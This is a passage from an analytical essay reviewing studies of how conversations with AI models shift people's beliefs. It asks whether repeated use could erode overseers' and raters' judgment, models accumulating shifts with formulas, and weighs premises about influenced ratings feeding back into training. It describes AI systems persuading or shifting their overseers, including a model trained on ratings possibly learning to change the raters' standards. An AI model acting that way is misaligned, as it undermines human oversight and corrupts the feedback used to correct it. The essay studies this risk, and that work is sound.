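A reviewer who consults a model all day may learn its habits, since she has far more exposure to it than someone who chats with one for ten minutes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the models became less persuasive over successive interactions, while the human persuaders did not. People who had already resisted a deceptive model were also much less likely to follow it later. The paper suggests that participants became attuned to the models' style.

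Long use of AI could also weaken the skill an overseer needs to check it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports on 67 people followed for a month. In each session, they judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The conversations improved accuracy by 21% on the items discussed. But on new items, unaided accuracy right after the conversations was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

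Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, did not change significantly, so the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is mixed. The study also compared the same people at different times, and the later items may have been harder. If the decline is real, it is a problem for oversight. This assistant nearly always argued for the correct answer, so an overseer could become worse at her job even if the AI persuades her of nothing false.

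Many overseers will not choose their AI tools. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which included four weeks of daily assigned conversations, concludes that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. Emotional support is very different from code review, but a company that requires its staff to use an assistant should not assume that reluctant users' preferences will stay the same.

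Carro and colleagues found the largest gains in accuracy when they combined the separate judgments of people who had read a debate. Weighting each vote by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question in groups of two to four people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Voting helps only if individual reviewers are more often right than wrong. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). This is 65% for p = 0.6 but 35% for p = 0.4. Three reviewers who have each heard a debate may therefore do better by voting than alone, while three who have each heard the same misleading adviser would do worse. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges with a wrong adviser were right 37% of the time, but nobody has tested voting in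 that situation.

Most overseers use assistants that nobody told to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations with about 600 people in four groups, including a control group whose opinions hardly changed. Conversations with a model shifted opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade, and the size and direction of the shift depended on the stance the model took. This agrees with the earlier experiments on slanted assistants. The effects of ordinary working conversations are probably smaller than those in the political studies, where the model argued as persuasively as it could, but they are not zero.

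### Adding up repeated conversations

Suppose that each conversation moves a person by s points, and that a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After the first conversation the shift is s. By the second, rs is left and the conversation adds another s. After n conversations the total is

s(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = s(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

which approaches s ÷ (1 − r) as n grows. Just before each conversation, the shift is r times as large.

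The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests values of about s = 10 and r = 0.4, with a month between conversations:

| Conversation | Shift just after (points) | Shift just before the next (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| Many | 16.7 | 6.7 |

Almost all of the build-up happens in the first three conversations. The larger figure applies to a rater who judges an answer immediately, and the smaller one to a committee member who votes a month after last discussing the issue with the AI.

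The model rests on three assumptions: every conversation has the same effect regardless of what came before, all conversations push the same way on the same question, and there is no ceiling. The last assumption fails with daily use. If the effect faded at a steady rate, keeping 40% of it over a month would mean keeping about 97% from one day to the next, and the limit would be 10 ÷ 0.03, or 333 points on a 100-point scale. The real daily figure is probably lower, because much of the fading seems to happen early, but the limit is very sensitive to it. The limit is 50 points for r = 0.8 and 100 for r = 0.9.

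A ceiling is easy to add. Let each conversation close a fixed share k of the distance D that is left between the person's original view and the end of the scale. The limit then becomes

kD ÷ (1 − r(1 − k))

For someone who starts at 50, D is 50, and k = 0.2 gives the same first shift of 10 points. With monthly conversations, the total shift approaches 14.7 points instead of 16.7. With daily conversations and r = 0.97, it approaches about 45 points, which would leave them at about 95 out of 100.

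Repetition could also reduce the effect of each conversation, as it did for the models whose persuasiveness declined. If the effect halves every time (10, 5, 2.5 points) and r stays at 0.4, the shift just after each conversation is 10, then 9, then 6.1, so it peaks on the first day. Shifts also don't accumulate if the subject keeps changing, or if a reviewer uses several assistants that lean in different directions.

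The formula's figure would be too low if the 14% that remained at the 2026 follow-up never faded. A dozen conversations that each produced a 10-point shift would then leave about 17 permanent points, and more conversations would keep raising the total until it hit the ceiling.

Nobody has measured s and r for the same people over many conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question in their 2026 paper. *Talk2AI* has a suitable design, with four weekly conversations, but neither number can be estimated from it because it had no control group. The three-week study of flattering advisers is the best evidence available. It gives little sign that effects on people's opinions accumulate, though its models were not arguing for any particular position.

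### The five premises again

Good evidence shows that conversation can change people's beliefs and attitudes, and the studies of judges and annotators show that this also happens when people are evaluating something rather than giving an opinion. Whether conversation changes people's values remains untested. Costello and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that when a model argued for one conspiracy theory, participants also came to believe more strongly in theories they hadn't discussed. In the moral experiments, people changed their verdicts on the cases they had talked about, but neither result shows that anyone adopted a new standard.

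AI systems can cause such changes when instructed to persuade, and also without such instructions, as the studies of spoken conversations and slanted assistants show. The more specific worry, that training on human ratings teaches a model to change the raters' standards, rests on theory. The closest test, with one of Anthropic's preference models, found little effect either way.

The evidence weakens the case that a single conversation about politics changes people's views for good. But a rater's judgments could still be affected, because she finishes her work before any change starts to fade. Reductions in conspiracy belief did last, but there the model argued for the true side, and it is unknown whether daily conversations would sustain a false belief.

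The studies support one half of the fourth premise more than the other. People do seem bad at noticing when they have been misled. They barely recognised false claims in the political experiments, and after consultancy their confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. Correction looks more hopeful, since feedback, an opposing AI and independent votes each improved people's judgments in at least one experiment. However, all three rely on a source that the first AI has not influenced. The experiments also used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether the judges had improved. A person who writes a model's principles has no such answers to check her judgments against, so nobody can tell her if she is repeatedly wrong.

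The last premise is that changed judgments feed back into the AI. Some feedback is certain, because developers train models on raters' choices, but none of these experiments compared models trained on influenced and uninfluenced ratings, so the effect of that influence on models is untested. Using models as raters might not solve the problem, because they can be influenced too. *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that models reacted more strongly than people to the same written reasons. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, a single adviser lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.
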